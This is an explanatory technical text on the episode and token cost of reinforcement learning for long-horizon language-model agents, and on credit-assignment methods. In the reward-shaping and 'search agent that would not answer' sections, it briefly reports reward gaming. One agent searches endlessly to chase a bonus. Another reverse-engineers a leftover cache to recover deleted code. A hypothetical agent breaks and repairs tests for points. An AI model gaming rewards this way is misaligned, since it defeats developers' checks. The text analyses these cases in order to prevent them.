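So far, the running example has assumed 100 updates of 1,024 episodes, whether the episodes are short or long. But a model might need many more long episodes than short ones to improve by the same amount, and the cost of training would then grow by much more than a factor of 48. Theorists have studied how the number of episodes needed depends on episode length. Their answers range from exponential growth to no growth, depending on what they assume the agent knows at the start and can observe along the way.

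### Searching for one correct sequence

In the worst case, a task is like a combination lock. The agent chooses one of A actions at each of T turns. One sequence of choices earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. A failed attempt rules out a single sequence without showing how many of its choices were right.

There are Aᵀ possible sequences, so the agent has to try about half of them for a 50% chance of opening the lock. With two actions per turn, that takes about 550 billion episodes for a 40-turn lock and about 5 × 10⁵⁷⁷ for a 1,920-turn lock. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that every learning algorithm faces some problem this hard.

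The lock is much easier to open if it visibly jams at the first wrong choice, because the agent can find the right choices one at a time, even though the reward still arrives only at the end. The agent can be in only T + 2 situations, one for each number of correct choices from 0 to T and one for a jammed lock. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a method called R-MAX, which systematically tries actions it hasn't tried before. If the environment has S situations and no randomness, R-MAX needs at most S × A episodes. That is 84 episodes for the 40-turn lock and 3,844 for the 1,920-turn lock.

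### Small problems in which situations repeat

The number of episodes needed for the jamming lock grows in proportion to T because a longer lock has more situations. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed would still grow in proportion to T if episodes got longer but the number of situations stayed the same.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong. Their result covers tabular problems, which have few enough situations and actions to list in a table. Rewards are never negative, and they add up to at most 1 per episode. An action's effect depends on the current situation but not on how many turns have passed. The aim is to find a policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible.

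The table gives the main terms of this result and two later ones, from *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) and *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022). It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Result | Episodes that are enough | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴ / ε³, times powers of log T | Logarithmic |
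| Li, Wang and Yang | (SA) to a power proportional to S, / ε⁵ | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | S⁹A³ / ε² | None |
| Minimum for any method | SA / ε² | None |

Wang and colleagues first reduce the infinite set of possible policies to a finite list. They round every probability and reward in the environment's rules to the nearest point on a fine grid. This leaves a finite number of possible environments, and they keep the best policy for each. At least one of these policies must be nearly optimal in the real environment. Longer episodes need a finer grid and therefore a longer list, but the logarithm of the list's length grows only as log T.

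The algorithm then scores every policy on the list without running each one. Whenever the agent takes an action, the algorithm records what happened next. To test another policy, it strings these records together into a simulated episode. It runs new episodes only if the records would run out too often. That happens only when the new policy takes some action in some situation at least twice as often as any earlier policy did. An episode has T steps, so the number of times a policy takes a given action in a given situation can double only about log₂ T times, which is about 5 times for 40 turns and 11 for 1,920.

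Li, Wang and Yang removed the remaining logarithm, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of situations. Zhang and colleagues avoided the exponential growth by adding an initial stage in which the agent tries to reach each situation in turn and collects as many samples there as it can.

Long episodes are an advantage in these proofs because each one supplies T records. The number of episodes can stay the same as T grows, but Li, Wang and Yang note that any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to T. With ten situations, two actions and ε = 0.1, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 800 billion episodes before the omitted factors, while the theoretical minimum is about 2,000. Wang and colleagues' algorithm would also take exponential time to run, as *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) points out. These results show how the number of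 episodes grows, but they aren't useful for estimating the cost of a training run.

They also don't usefully apply to language-model agents. Two attempts at a task usually diverge within a few sentences and almost never match again, because an agent's situation is everything in the episode so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a table of every possible ten-token text would have 10⁵⁰ rows.

The text normally gets longer with each turn, so a situation from turn 10 also can't recur at turn 500. The agent therefore loses the other advantage of the tabular setting, the ability to reuse at one turn what it learned at another. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the environment's rules can differ from step to step, the agent has T times as much to learn. Their formula for this case implies that the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to T.

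A neural network can still learn from situations that never repeat, because it produces similar outputs for similar texts. Wang and colleagues discuss theories that allow for this generalisation. In nearly all of these theories at the time, the number of episodes needed still grew as a power of T, except where the environment had no randomness.

### Noise in the policy gradient

Group-relative training doesn't keep a table of situations. It estimates the policy gradient from a batch of episodes, and the noise in that estimate depends on T. To keep the derivation simple, let R be the episode's score, between 0 and 1, with no average subtracted. One episode gives the estimate

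ĝ = R × Σₜ Xₜ, where Xₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In a given situation, Xₜ averages to zero over the actions the model might take. The average weights each action's ∇ log π(a | s) by the action's probability, which gives ∇π(a | s), the change in that probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0.

It follows that the terms from different turns are uncorrelated. The average squared length of their sum is therefore just the sum of their own average squared lengths. If each of these is at most C, the total is at most CT, and since R is never more than 1,

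variance of ĝ ≤ C × T

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the accumulating noise to a random walk. After 48 times as many steps, the walk's typical distance from the start is about seven times as large, and the variance, which is the square of that distance, is 48 times as large. The bound in the proof depends on the total reward staying between 0 and 1. If the agent could earn up to one point on every turn, the bound would grow as T³.

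Averaging over a batch of B episodes divides the variance by B. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the true gradient, g. Wei and colleagues define the noise scale ν as the variance for one episode divided by the squared length of the average estimate, which here is g. The cosine of the angle between the batch's estimate and the true gradient is then about

1 / √(1 + ν/B)

A batch of ν episodes gives a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees. To keep the same accuracy, the batch size B has to grow in proportion to ν. If the variance grows in proportion to T and g stays the same size, B also has to grow in proportion to T. Each episode has T times as many tokens as a single turn, so the total number of tokens grows as T².

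In the running example, an update on long episodes would then need 49,152 episodes instead of 1,024. Those episodes would total 236 billion tokens, 2,304 times the 102 million in an update on short episodes. At K3's list prices, generation would cost about $2.1 million per update instead of $44,000. The additional episodes could run in parallel, so a developer with enough hardware would pay more but wouldn't wait longer. Dividing each episode's gradient by its length wouldn't help, because it reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor.

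This calculation assumes that the true gradient doesn't grow with T. That is reasonable if one early decision determines the result, because the other turns then add only noise. But if the same skill, such as reading error messages carefully, helps on every turn, the contributions from different turns point in similar directions and can add up. The number of episodes needed might then grow more slowly than T, or not at all.

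Wei and colleagues measured gradient noise in two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a jointed runner move forward. They used small networks and estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes. When episode length rose by a factor of 40, from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale of the group-relative estimate rose by a factor of 41 for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28 for the runner (from 144 to 4,032). The true gradient also grew, so the variance must have grown by more than the noise scale did. Increases this close to 40 may therefore be partly a coincidence. They didn't repeat the measurements on language models.

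Subtracting the group's average score usually reduces the noise but doesn't stop it from growing with T. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) raises the same objection as Tan and colleagues to using a shared average in long episodes.

The noise grows with T because the agent samples a separate action on every turn. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that instead randomly changes the weights at the start of each episode, so this source of noise doesn't depend on T. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, but cautions that long tasks may still be harder because their scores can be rarer or less informative.

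### One bit per episode

A pass-or-fail result also contains very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) by comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. That is the most a model could learn from each token early in pretraining. Later, the model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that each token offers about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail result offers at most 1 bit for the whole episode. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the average is

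−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a more predictable result gives the developer less new information.

Ord estimates that the long reasoning episodes used to train early models such as o1 were at least 10,000 tokens long, which would give less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, he uses METR's tests, in which OpenAI's o3 could read and generate about 16 million tokens per task. He guesses that it generated about 1 million of these. An agent training on such tasks would get less than one bit per million generated tokens, roughly a millionth of what pretraining provides for the same computation.

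In the running example, the agent generates 50,000 tokens per bit in short episodes and 2.4 million in long ones. In both cases, the 1,024 results in one update contain at most 1,024 bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining could provide that much information in about 340 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn far less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters. If a developer gives partial scores, a 32-bit score could in theory provide up to 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also draws wider conclusions about AI progress, but the limit alone doesn't establish how many episodes a model needs.

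### Why the results are compatible

The table compares how the training requirements grow with the number of turns, assuming that each turn adds about the same number of tokens.

| Case | Main assumptions | Episodes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | No prior knowledge, no partial feedback | Aᵀ | T × Aᵀ |
| Small tabular problem | Situations repeat, rules don't change with time | Constant or logarithmic | About T |
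| Policy gradient | One outcome reward, true gradient stays the same size | T | T² |
| Information limit | Success rate near 50%, fixed number of bits to learn | At least constant | At least T |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from what is being counted. A theorist who counts episodes can correctly conclude that longer horizons don't make learning harder, even though the developer pays for T times as many tokens. Much of the rest comes from whether situations repeat. In the original lock, every sequence of choices leads to a different situation, so S grows exponentially with T. A bound that depends only on S and A can therefore be enormous even though T doesn't appear in it.

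The information limit is also consistent with the lock once it accounts for the success rate. The combination of a two-action, 40-turn lock contains only 40 bits, so 40 episodes would be enough to find it if each provided one bit. But almost every attempt fails, so each result provides only about 40 trillionths of a bit on average. Collecting 40 bits at that rate takes roughly a trillion episodes.

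### The effective horizon and pretrained models

Many tasks with long episodes are much easier than the lock. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call the effective horizon, which they define using a simple learning algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It runs m episodes for each sequence and chooses actions at random after those k steps. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average score and moves on to the next step. The total number of timesteps is

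T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. It replaces T in the exponent of the worst-case formula. For the lock, H is about T, because random choices after a correct start almost never open it. If the agent instead earns a point for every correct choice before its first mistake, H barely depends on T. A correct first choice then earns at least one point no matter what follows, so a few random episodes are enough to identify it.

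The effective horizon stays just as short if the agent receives all its points at the end, so delaying the reward does not by itself make learning exponentially hard. A score that gives no credit for partial success is a greater problem, because a good decision then raises the score only if the agent also gets everything else right.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well the effective horizon predicts learning time in 155 game environments with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. One was the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions per step. For this environment, the worst-case formula gives a learning time of about 10²⁵ timesteps. The environment's effective horizon is at most 10.2, and PPO learned the best policy in fewer than 1.5 million timesteps. Across the environments PPO solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual learning time was 0.81 for the effective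 horizon and 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

The same definition can account for a pretrained model if the algorithm completes its trial episodes with the pretrained policy instead of random actions. A good early decision is then more likely to lead to success. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of the environments and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in learning time. However, the theory applies only to environments without randomness, computing H requires a complete table of situations, and the formula leaves out generalisation. Nobody could calculate H for a coding agent this way, but the idea helps explain why such an agent can learn at all.

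A language model that chose tokens at random would almost never write a working program. Pretraining makes sensible commands likely, and even a 1% success rate provides some successes to learn from. But at that rate, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts at the same task would contain no success and contribute nothing to the update.

### Constant errors and recovery

A pretrained agent can choose well on nearly every turn and still have almost no chance of finishing a long task. Suppose it has the same probability e of making a fatal error on each turn. Its chance of completing T turns is

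(1 − e)ᵀ

| Chance of a fatal error per turn | Success over 40 turns | Success over 1,920 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 4 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 96% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 83% |

With a 1% error rate per turn, the agent would succeed on most of the short episodes in the running example but on only about one in 240 million of the long ones. Running 240 million long episodes to the end would cost about $10 billion at K3's list prices. Reinforcement learning could hardly begin, because nearly every group would consist entirely of failures. To succeed half the time over 1,920 turns, the agent would have to limit fatal errors to about one turn in 2,800.

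The calculation depends heavily on how many errors are fatal. A coding agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and can try again. If the agent makes an error on 1% of turns and repairs 95% of those errors, its fatal error rate is 0.05% per turn, and its chance of completing 1,920 turns rises from 4 in a billion to 38%.

If every error remains repairable, success doesn't have to fall exponentially at all. Suppose that an agent with working code has a 1% chance of breaking it on each turn, and an agent with broken code has a 10% chance of fixing it. Over many turns, the share of the time that the code works approaches

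10% / (10% + 1%) = 91%

If the tests check only the final code, the agent succeeds about 91% of the time, whether it runs for 40 turns or 1,920. Real tasks fall between these extremes because only some errors are easy to correct. An agent can fix a typo, but it may not be able to recover a file after deleting the only copy, and it may not notice an error until much later.

Recovering from errors also makes episodes longer. *Agentic ESOpt* distinguishes the number of turns an agent takes from the minimum needed for success, and notes that failed or unproductive actions can push the number far above that minimum. With a 1% error rate, an agent would make about 19 errors in 1,920 turns. If each repair took 10 turns, the repairs would add about 10% to the episode. This is a small drawback compared with losing the episode, although the extra turns also add noise to the policy gradient.

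The assumption that every turn is equally risky is also doubtful. If an agent's failures came from independent errors with a constant probability, it would succeed in all six of METR's attempts on only about 1 in 64 tasks with a 50% success rate. But METR's GPT-5 agent did so on roughly a third of the tasks near its time horizon. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from particular steps the agent either can or can't do. A longer task may be harder mainly because it is more likely to contain a step the agent can't do, and retrying would then help much less than the constant-error model predicts.

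## Assigning credit to decisions within an episode

If most of the difficulty of a long task lies in a few steps, an update that weights every step equally will mostly reinforce or discourage steps that did not affect the outcome. Researchers have proposed many ways to find the steps that affected it. These methods differ mainly in where they get this information and how much extra computation they need.

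### One mistake in a failed episode

Suppose agents in the running example have 40 turns to repair a program, and 4 of the 16 attempts in a group succeed. In one attempt, the agent finds the bug on turn 11, which raises its chance of success from 25% to 60%. On turn 12, it overwrites the only copy of a data file that the tests need, and its chance falls to 5%. It spends the remaining 28 turns trying to rebuild the file and fails.

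Group-relative training gives all 40 turns an advantage of −0.25. Ideally, each turn would get credit for the change it made. With V(s) for the chance of success from situation s, that credit is

Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is +0.35 for finding the bug and −0.55 for overwriting the file. The last 28 turns together account for the remaining −0.05. The total is −0.25, the same number that group-relative training gives to every turn. But the training program has no direct access to V, so it has to estimate V or use a substitute.

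### Critics and fresh continuations

A critic learns V from earlier episodes by adjusting its predictions to reduce their squared error against the final scores. A good critic would predict about 60% before turn 12 and 5% after it. A poor one might predict 30% until the end, so the last turn would get the blame instead of the mistake at turn 12.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested critics on mathematics problems and found that they barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Their own method drops the critic. The model resumes from an intermediate point K times, and the average final score of these continuations estimates V at that point:

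V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

Suppose K = 10, and six continuations from just before turn 12 succeed but only one from just after it does. The mistake's estimated advantage is then 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The estimate is right on average for any K, and a larger K makes it less noisy.

The cost rises steeply with episode length. Running ten continuations from each of 40 turns takes as much computation as 200 extra episodes, because each continuation is half an episode long on average. At K3's list prices, that adds $180 to the cost of one short training episode. For the long episode, the same procedure takes the equivalent of 9,600 extra long episodes and costs about $415,000, because it has 48 times as many starting points and each continuation is 48 times as long. Checking only ten points would reduce this to about 50 extra long episodes, or $2,200. Kazemnejad and colleagues also reduce the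 computation by making one estimate per reasoning step instead of one per token.

A mathematics solution is only text, so the model can resume it from any point by rereading the text up to there. To resume a coding agent, the developer must also restore the sandbox's files and running programs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that even rereading the text may not exactly reproduce the model's original state, and recommends measuring how much identical replays differ.

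Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO reached the other methods' best scores, including those of PPO with a critic and GRPO, in as little as a third of the wall-clock time. That time includes generating the continuations, but each problem needed only a single answer without tools.

Critics may also work better in larger models. Tan and colleagues list results for ALFWorld, a simulated environment in which an agent does household tasks through text commands. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO with a critic scored 54.4%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% to 77.6%. *TPPO* (2026) tries to improve credit assignment by changing how the critic learns, without extra episodes or step-by-step labels. A good critic could also save computation by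 identifying hopeless episodes early.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

The attempts in a group sometimes pass through the same state and then take different actions. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in a method called GiGPO. For each action, the training program computes the return Rₜ, the reward that came after it, with later rewards discounted. It then compares this with the average return of all actions that started from the same state:

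Aₜ = A_episode + ω × (Rₜ − average R from the same state)

The constant ω sets the weight of the comparison, and one version also divides the difference by the standard deviation. Suppose five of the 16 attempts reach the state our agent was in after turn 11, and three of those five succeed. With no discounting, the average return of the five is 0.6, so overwriting the file gets a step-level advantage of −0.6 on top of the usual −0.25.

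Discounting also lets the method find wasted steps in successful episodes. Feng and colleagues describe an agent in WebShop that opens the wrong item, goes back to the search results and opens the right one. Both clicks start from the same page and lead to a purchase, but the first is further from the reward, so its discounted return is lower.

GiGPO runs no extra episodes and adds less than 0.002% to the training time, but it needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. This is easy in WebShop, where a page looks the same on every visit, but two coding agents will rarely have identical files and running programs after an hour's work. If no other attempt reaches the state our agent was in just before turn 12, the average contains only our agent's own return. The difference between that return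 and the average is then zero, and the mistake gets −0.25 like every other turn.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the balance between the two signals at each turn. Its method, GACA, uses

Aₜ = (1 − λₜ) × A_episode + λₜ × A_step, where λₜ = min(0.5 + 0.25cₜ, 1)

Here cₜ measures how improbable the response was under the model, relative to the average for that episode. If the command that overwrote the file was twice as surprising as usual, λ is 1 and the mistake gets the full −0.6. For a routine command with c = 0.6, it gets about −0.48. This scaling rightly penalizes a mistake more when the agent was unsure, but an agent can also make a disastrous mistake with complete confidence.

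### Judging actions in hindsight

If an action becomes more likely once we know that the episode succeeded, it probably helped. Hindsight methods measure this with the ratio

ρ = π(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and calculates the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. It replaces the fraction's denominator with the average of these probabilities over the episode. The calculation makes another pass over the existing episode without generating new text, and takes 8.3% of the training time.

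HCAPO then multiplies the ratio by the episode's discounted final score. For our failed agent that score is zero, so the product is zero both for finding the bug and for destroying the file. The model can learn about turn 12 only from the successful attempts, where HCAPO gives extra credit to an agent that copied the file first.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid this limitation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is

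π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

If each action has only one possible result, a new situation s′, then P(success | s, a) is V(s′). The ratio ρ is therefore V(s′) / V(s), and its logarithm gives the credit

log V(s′) − log V(s)

This is +0.88 for finding the bug and −2.48 for overwriting the file. To estimate V, the training program merges all the attempts in a group into one graph, in which identical states share a node. Success has a value of 1, failure has a value of 0, and every other state has 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. The factor of 0.95 penalizes detours. The graph computation takes 0.062% of the training time.

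The training program then compares each action's credit with that of other actions taken from the same state. If a state occurs only once in the group, the step-level advantage is zero. Like GiGPO, GraphHCA therefore gives every action in an attempt the same credit when the attempts share no states.

### Credit from the agent's own summaries

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents that compress their context with summaries. The agent must cite the earlier turns that contained critical evidence, and these citations determine which turns are weighted differently. In a successful episode, cited turns get extra credit. This bonus is larger if at least two successful episodes and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and it disappears if any failed episode does.

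In our failed episode, overwriting the file would get extra blame only if the agent cited that turn, at least one other failed attempt cited a similar action, and no successful attempt did. With a weight of 2, for example, the advantage for overwriting the file would go from −0.25 to −0.5, while finding the bug would still get −0.25. This rule is good at identifying mistakes that recur across attempts, but it cannot single out a mistake made in only one.

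Matching is less strict than in GiGPO, since two searches count as similar if they return many of the same documents. On 83 test questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% with Self-Credit, 36.9% with summaries but uniform credit, and 33.3% with GRPO. The comparison with uniform credit is the fairest because those two agents used about the same number of turns, 39 and 41, while the GRPO agent used 13. The 10-point difference between them is about eight questions. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 32.1% to 40.6%, but it used nearly three times as many turns as the agent with uniform credit.

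### Written feedback at the point of error

When an episode contains hundreds of tool calls, the final reward barely reflects a single mistake, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct individual mistakes without relying on that reward. The training program inserts a short hint just before the bad turn, such as a list of the available tools, and recalculates the model's probabilities for that turn. It then removes the hint and trains the model to match those probabilities.

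For turn 12, a hint such as "this is the only copy of the file" would make overwriting it less likely, and the update would not affect the diagnosis on turn 11. The extra computation is small because the model only has to process the selected turn again. Finding that turn is harder. A failed tool call produces an error message, but the damage to the data file might go unnoticed until the tests run 28 turns later, and a person or another model would have to trace it back to turn 12.

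Cursor used this method on a wide range of behaviour, from coding style to communication, alongside reinforcement learning on the final reward. The model is based on Kimi K2.5, so it is over a hundred times larger than most models in the academic studies. Cursor does not report a score for the same training without the hints.

### Process rewards and reward shaping

A process reward model scores each step as the agent takes it. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trains one on the results of many episodes, so that its score for an action approaches the average final score of episodes that continue from that action. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes a similar model that scores an action on both its chance of leading to success and its relation to the steps around it. In our example, an accurate model would score overwriting the file at about 0.05.

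Choudhury reports that 3-billion-parameter models trained with process rewards did better on ALFWorld than GPT-4o, a much larger model. This is weak evidence for process rewards, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO also beats GPT-4o by a wide margin. GPT-4o had no training on these tasks and solves only 48% of them in Tan and colleagues' table.

A developer also has to decide how to turn the scores into rewards. If the reward on each turn were the agent's estimated chance of success, the agent would earn 0.6 per turn after finding the bug. Rereading the code for 100 turns would then earn it 60 points, compared with 1 for finishing the repair.

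Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which intermediate rewards avoid this problem. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function that scores situations, and rewards each step with

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the potentials in the middle of the episode cancel, and the total is Φ(end) − Φ(start). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when an episode ends, the final potential must be zero whatever the result. The total is then −Φ(start) however the agent does the task, so the best policy stays the best even if the potential is a bad guide to progress. A bad potential can still slow learning.

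If a developer gives an agent 0.1 points each time a test goes from failing to passing, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by breaking the test and repairing it. With a potential of 0.1 per passing test, the agent also loses 0.1 whenever it breaks the test, so the loop earns nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. It also states that a reward for moving between situations must be based on a potential, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, if it is to leave the best policy unchanged in every possible environment.

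Giving each bonus only once prevents loops, but it can still change which policy is best. Suppose that success earns 1 point and reproducing a bug earns a one-time bonus of 0.5. An agent that always reproduces the bug and then succeeds 20% of the time averages 0.7 points, while one that skips this step and succeeds 60% of the time averages 0.6. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same general point about milestones and adds that bonuses on every step can favour longer episodes.

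When γ = 1, potential-based rewards have no effect on group-relative training, which uses only an episode's total score. They add the same constant to the scores of all 16 attempts, and subtracting the group average removes it. Any added reward that does have an effect therefore lacks the theorem's general guarantee. A potential helps only if the training program computes a separate advantage for each turn. If Φ is the critic's prediction, the reward for a turn is the change in the predicted chance of success, which is the ideal credit described at the start of this section.

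Some developers use unsafe rewards temporarily. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the episode's score and a negative one subtracts 0.1. An agent that praised itself on all 40 turns would earn 4 points, four times the reward for success, and over 1,920 turns it would earn 192. The assessments therefore have no weight for the first 40 updates, have full weight from update 50 to 70, and are phased out by update 80. *ELLA* (2021) instead subtracts the intermediate rewards at the end of each successful episode and keeps them small enough that no failure can outscore the best successes.

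### A search agent that would not answer

Yin and colleagues found what seems to be a case of reward gaming when they removed Self-Credit's extra blame for turns cited repeatedly in failed attempts. The 8-billion-parameter agent learned to search excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Its score fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below plain GRPO's 27.7%. They think the agent was probably pursuing the bonus for cited turns. Each additional search that looked useful earned more credit, although the bonus applied only to successful episodes.

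Agents can game final rewards too. Cursor created tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking its agent, Composer 2.5, to write it again. In one case, the agent found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool and reverse-engineered its format to recover a deleted function signature. Intermediate rewards give an agent more scores to exploit, and each needs its own checks.

Chen and colleagues warn that evaluation may miss such problems if it relies on the same assumptions about progress as the training rewards. If both give credit for opening relevant documents, for example, an agent that opens many but never answers could appear to have improved. The final accuracy revealed the problem in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

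### Gains over plain outcome rewards

The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in the two most common test environments. Each cell gives the success rate with GRPO, then the rate with the new method. Self-Guide is Wang and colleagues' self-assessment method.

| Method | Extra computation | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Under 0.002% of training time | 77.6% → 90.8% | 66.1% → 75.2% |
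| HCAPO | 8.3% of training time | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 0.062% of training time | 73.4% → 96.9% | 75.4% → 82.4% |
| GACA | 0.02% of training time | 77.6% → 98.2% | 66.1% → 83.6% |
| Self-Guide | A short text before each action | 83.6% → 95.3% | 65.6% → 80.5% |

GRPO scores differ by about 10 points between papers that use the same model and environments. On WebShop, GRPO in Zhu and colleagues' table does as well as GiGPO in Feng and colleagues' experiments. The HCAPO and GACA papers took their GRPO scores from Feng and colleagues instead of running GRPO, so some of their reported gains could come from differences in the training setup.

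GACA's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model show how large this effect can be. GACA reported a score of 96.9% on ALFWorld, 24 points above the published GRPO score of 72.8%. But a control with the same training setup and only episode-level credit reached 85.9%, so more than half of the gain came from something other than step-level credit. One likely reason is longer training, since GACA used 300 updates, twice as many as Zhu and colleagues. The 96.9% score also came from the best checkpoint, at update 275. At update 150, the score was 92.2%.

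The control still leaves a gain of 11 points at nearly equal computation. A fixed, equal mixture of episode and step credit accounts for 7 of these points, and adapting the mixture adds the other 4. GraphHCA's paper also reports training all methods with groups of 8 attempts for 150 updates, and its smaller model reached GRPO's final score in about a third of the updates. HCAPO uses 8.3% more computation than GRPO. Giving GRPO the same increase would add less than one attempt to each group of eight, which is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points. Self-Guide's comparison is less equal because of its extra text. On ALFWorld, that text alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 92.2%, before the assessments counted as rewards.

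Even so, most of the improvement over an untrained model comes from plain outcome rewards. On ALFWorld, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 14.8% to 77.6%, and GiGPO added another 13 points. On BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO accounted for 22 of the 36 points that the 32-billion-parameter model gained with Self-Credit. Cursor also gave every token the final reward when it trained Composer 2 on tasks with hundreds of tool calls. These results show that uniform credit can work on fairly long tasks, but they don't measure how many episodes a finer method would have saved.

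A method that works in one environment can lower performance in another. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B, a small model from Google, to do web research and tested it on the GAIA benchmark. GRPO raised its score from 23.4% to 34.3%, while GiGPO lowered it to 13.3%. On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO scored higher than GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model and slightly lower with the 8-billion-parameter one. Yin and colleagues were testing a competing method, so they may not have found the best settings for GiGPO, but their result is a reason not to assume that GiGPO's gains on ALFWorld carry over to other environments.

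ALFWorld episodes last at most 50 turns and contain little more than 20,000 tokens. WebShop allows 15 turns in most of these experiments, and Tan and colleagues' agents needed only six to eight. The long episode in the running example has 1,920 turns and about 240 times as many tokens as a full ALFWorld episode. Finer credit should be more valuable there, because the noise from uniform credit grows with the number of turns. But GiGPO, GraphHCA and GACA rely on comparisons between attempts that return to the same state, which will rarely happen in an eight-hour coding task. Critics, hindsight prompts and written hints don't depend on repeated states. Cursor has used written hints in episodes of hundreds of thousands of tokens, but their contribution is unknown because no comparison has been published.

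## Shortened episodes, starts partway through and estimated values

Finer credit makes better use of an episode, but the agent in the running example still works for eight hours before it gets a score. A developer can shorten that time by training on part of the task. The agent can stop early and get a score for its unfinished work, or it can start from a saved point late in the task. It can also stop early and have a critic estimate what the rest of the task would have earned.

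### Grading unfinished work

*KLong* takes the simplest approach, which is to stop every attempt early. The limit was 2 hours in the first stage of training, 4 hours in the second and 6 hours in the third. A full attempt at the task, reproducing a machine-learning paper, can take more than 12 hours, and KLong's developers considered reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible.

This works because an unfinished attempt can earn points. PaperBench, the 20-paper benchmark they tested the agent on, uses a language model to compare the agent's code with a detailed rubric. The version they used doesn't run the code, so the agent gets credit for whatever parts it has written. With a pass-or-fail test suite, nearly every attempt stopped that early would score zero, and the agent would learn nothing from it through group-relative training.

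In the running example, a two-hour limit would cut the long episode to 480 turns and 1.2 million tokens. At K3's list prices, generation would cost about $11,000 per update instead of $44,000, and 100 synchronous updates would take 200 hours instead of 800.

KLong's developers first trained the model to imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attempts were too long for the context window, so the developers split each one into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the task and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a later stretch of work. After this training, the agent worked for an average of 733 turns and 8.9 hours, up from 115 turns and 1.5 hours. The developers split attempts the same way during reinforcement learning.

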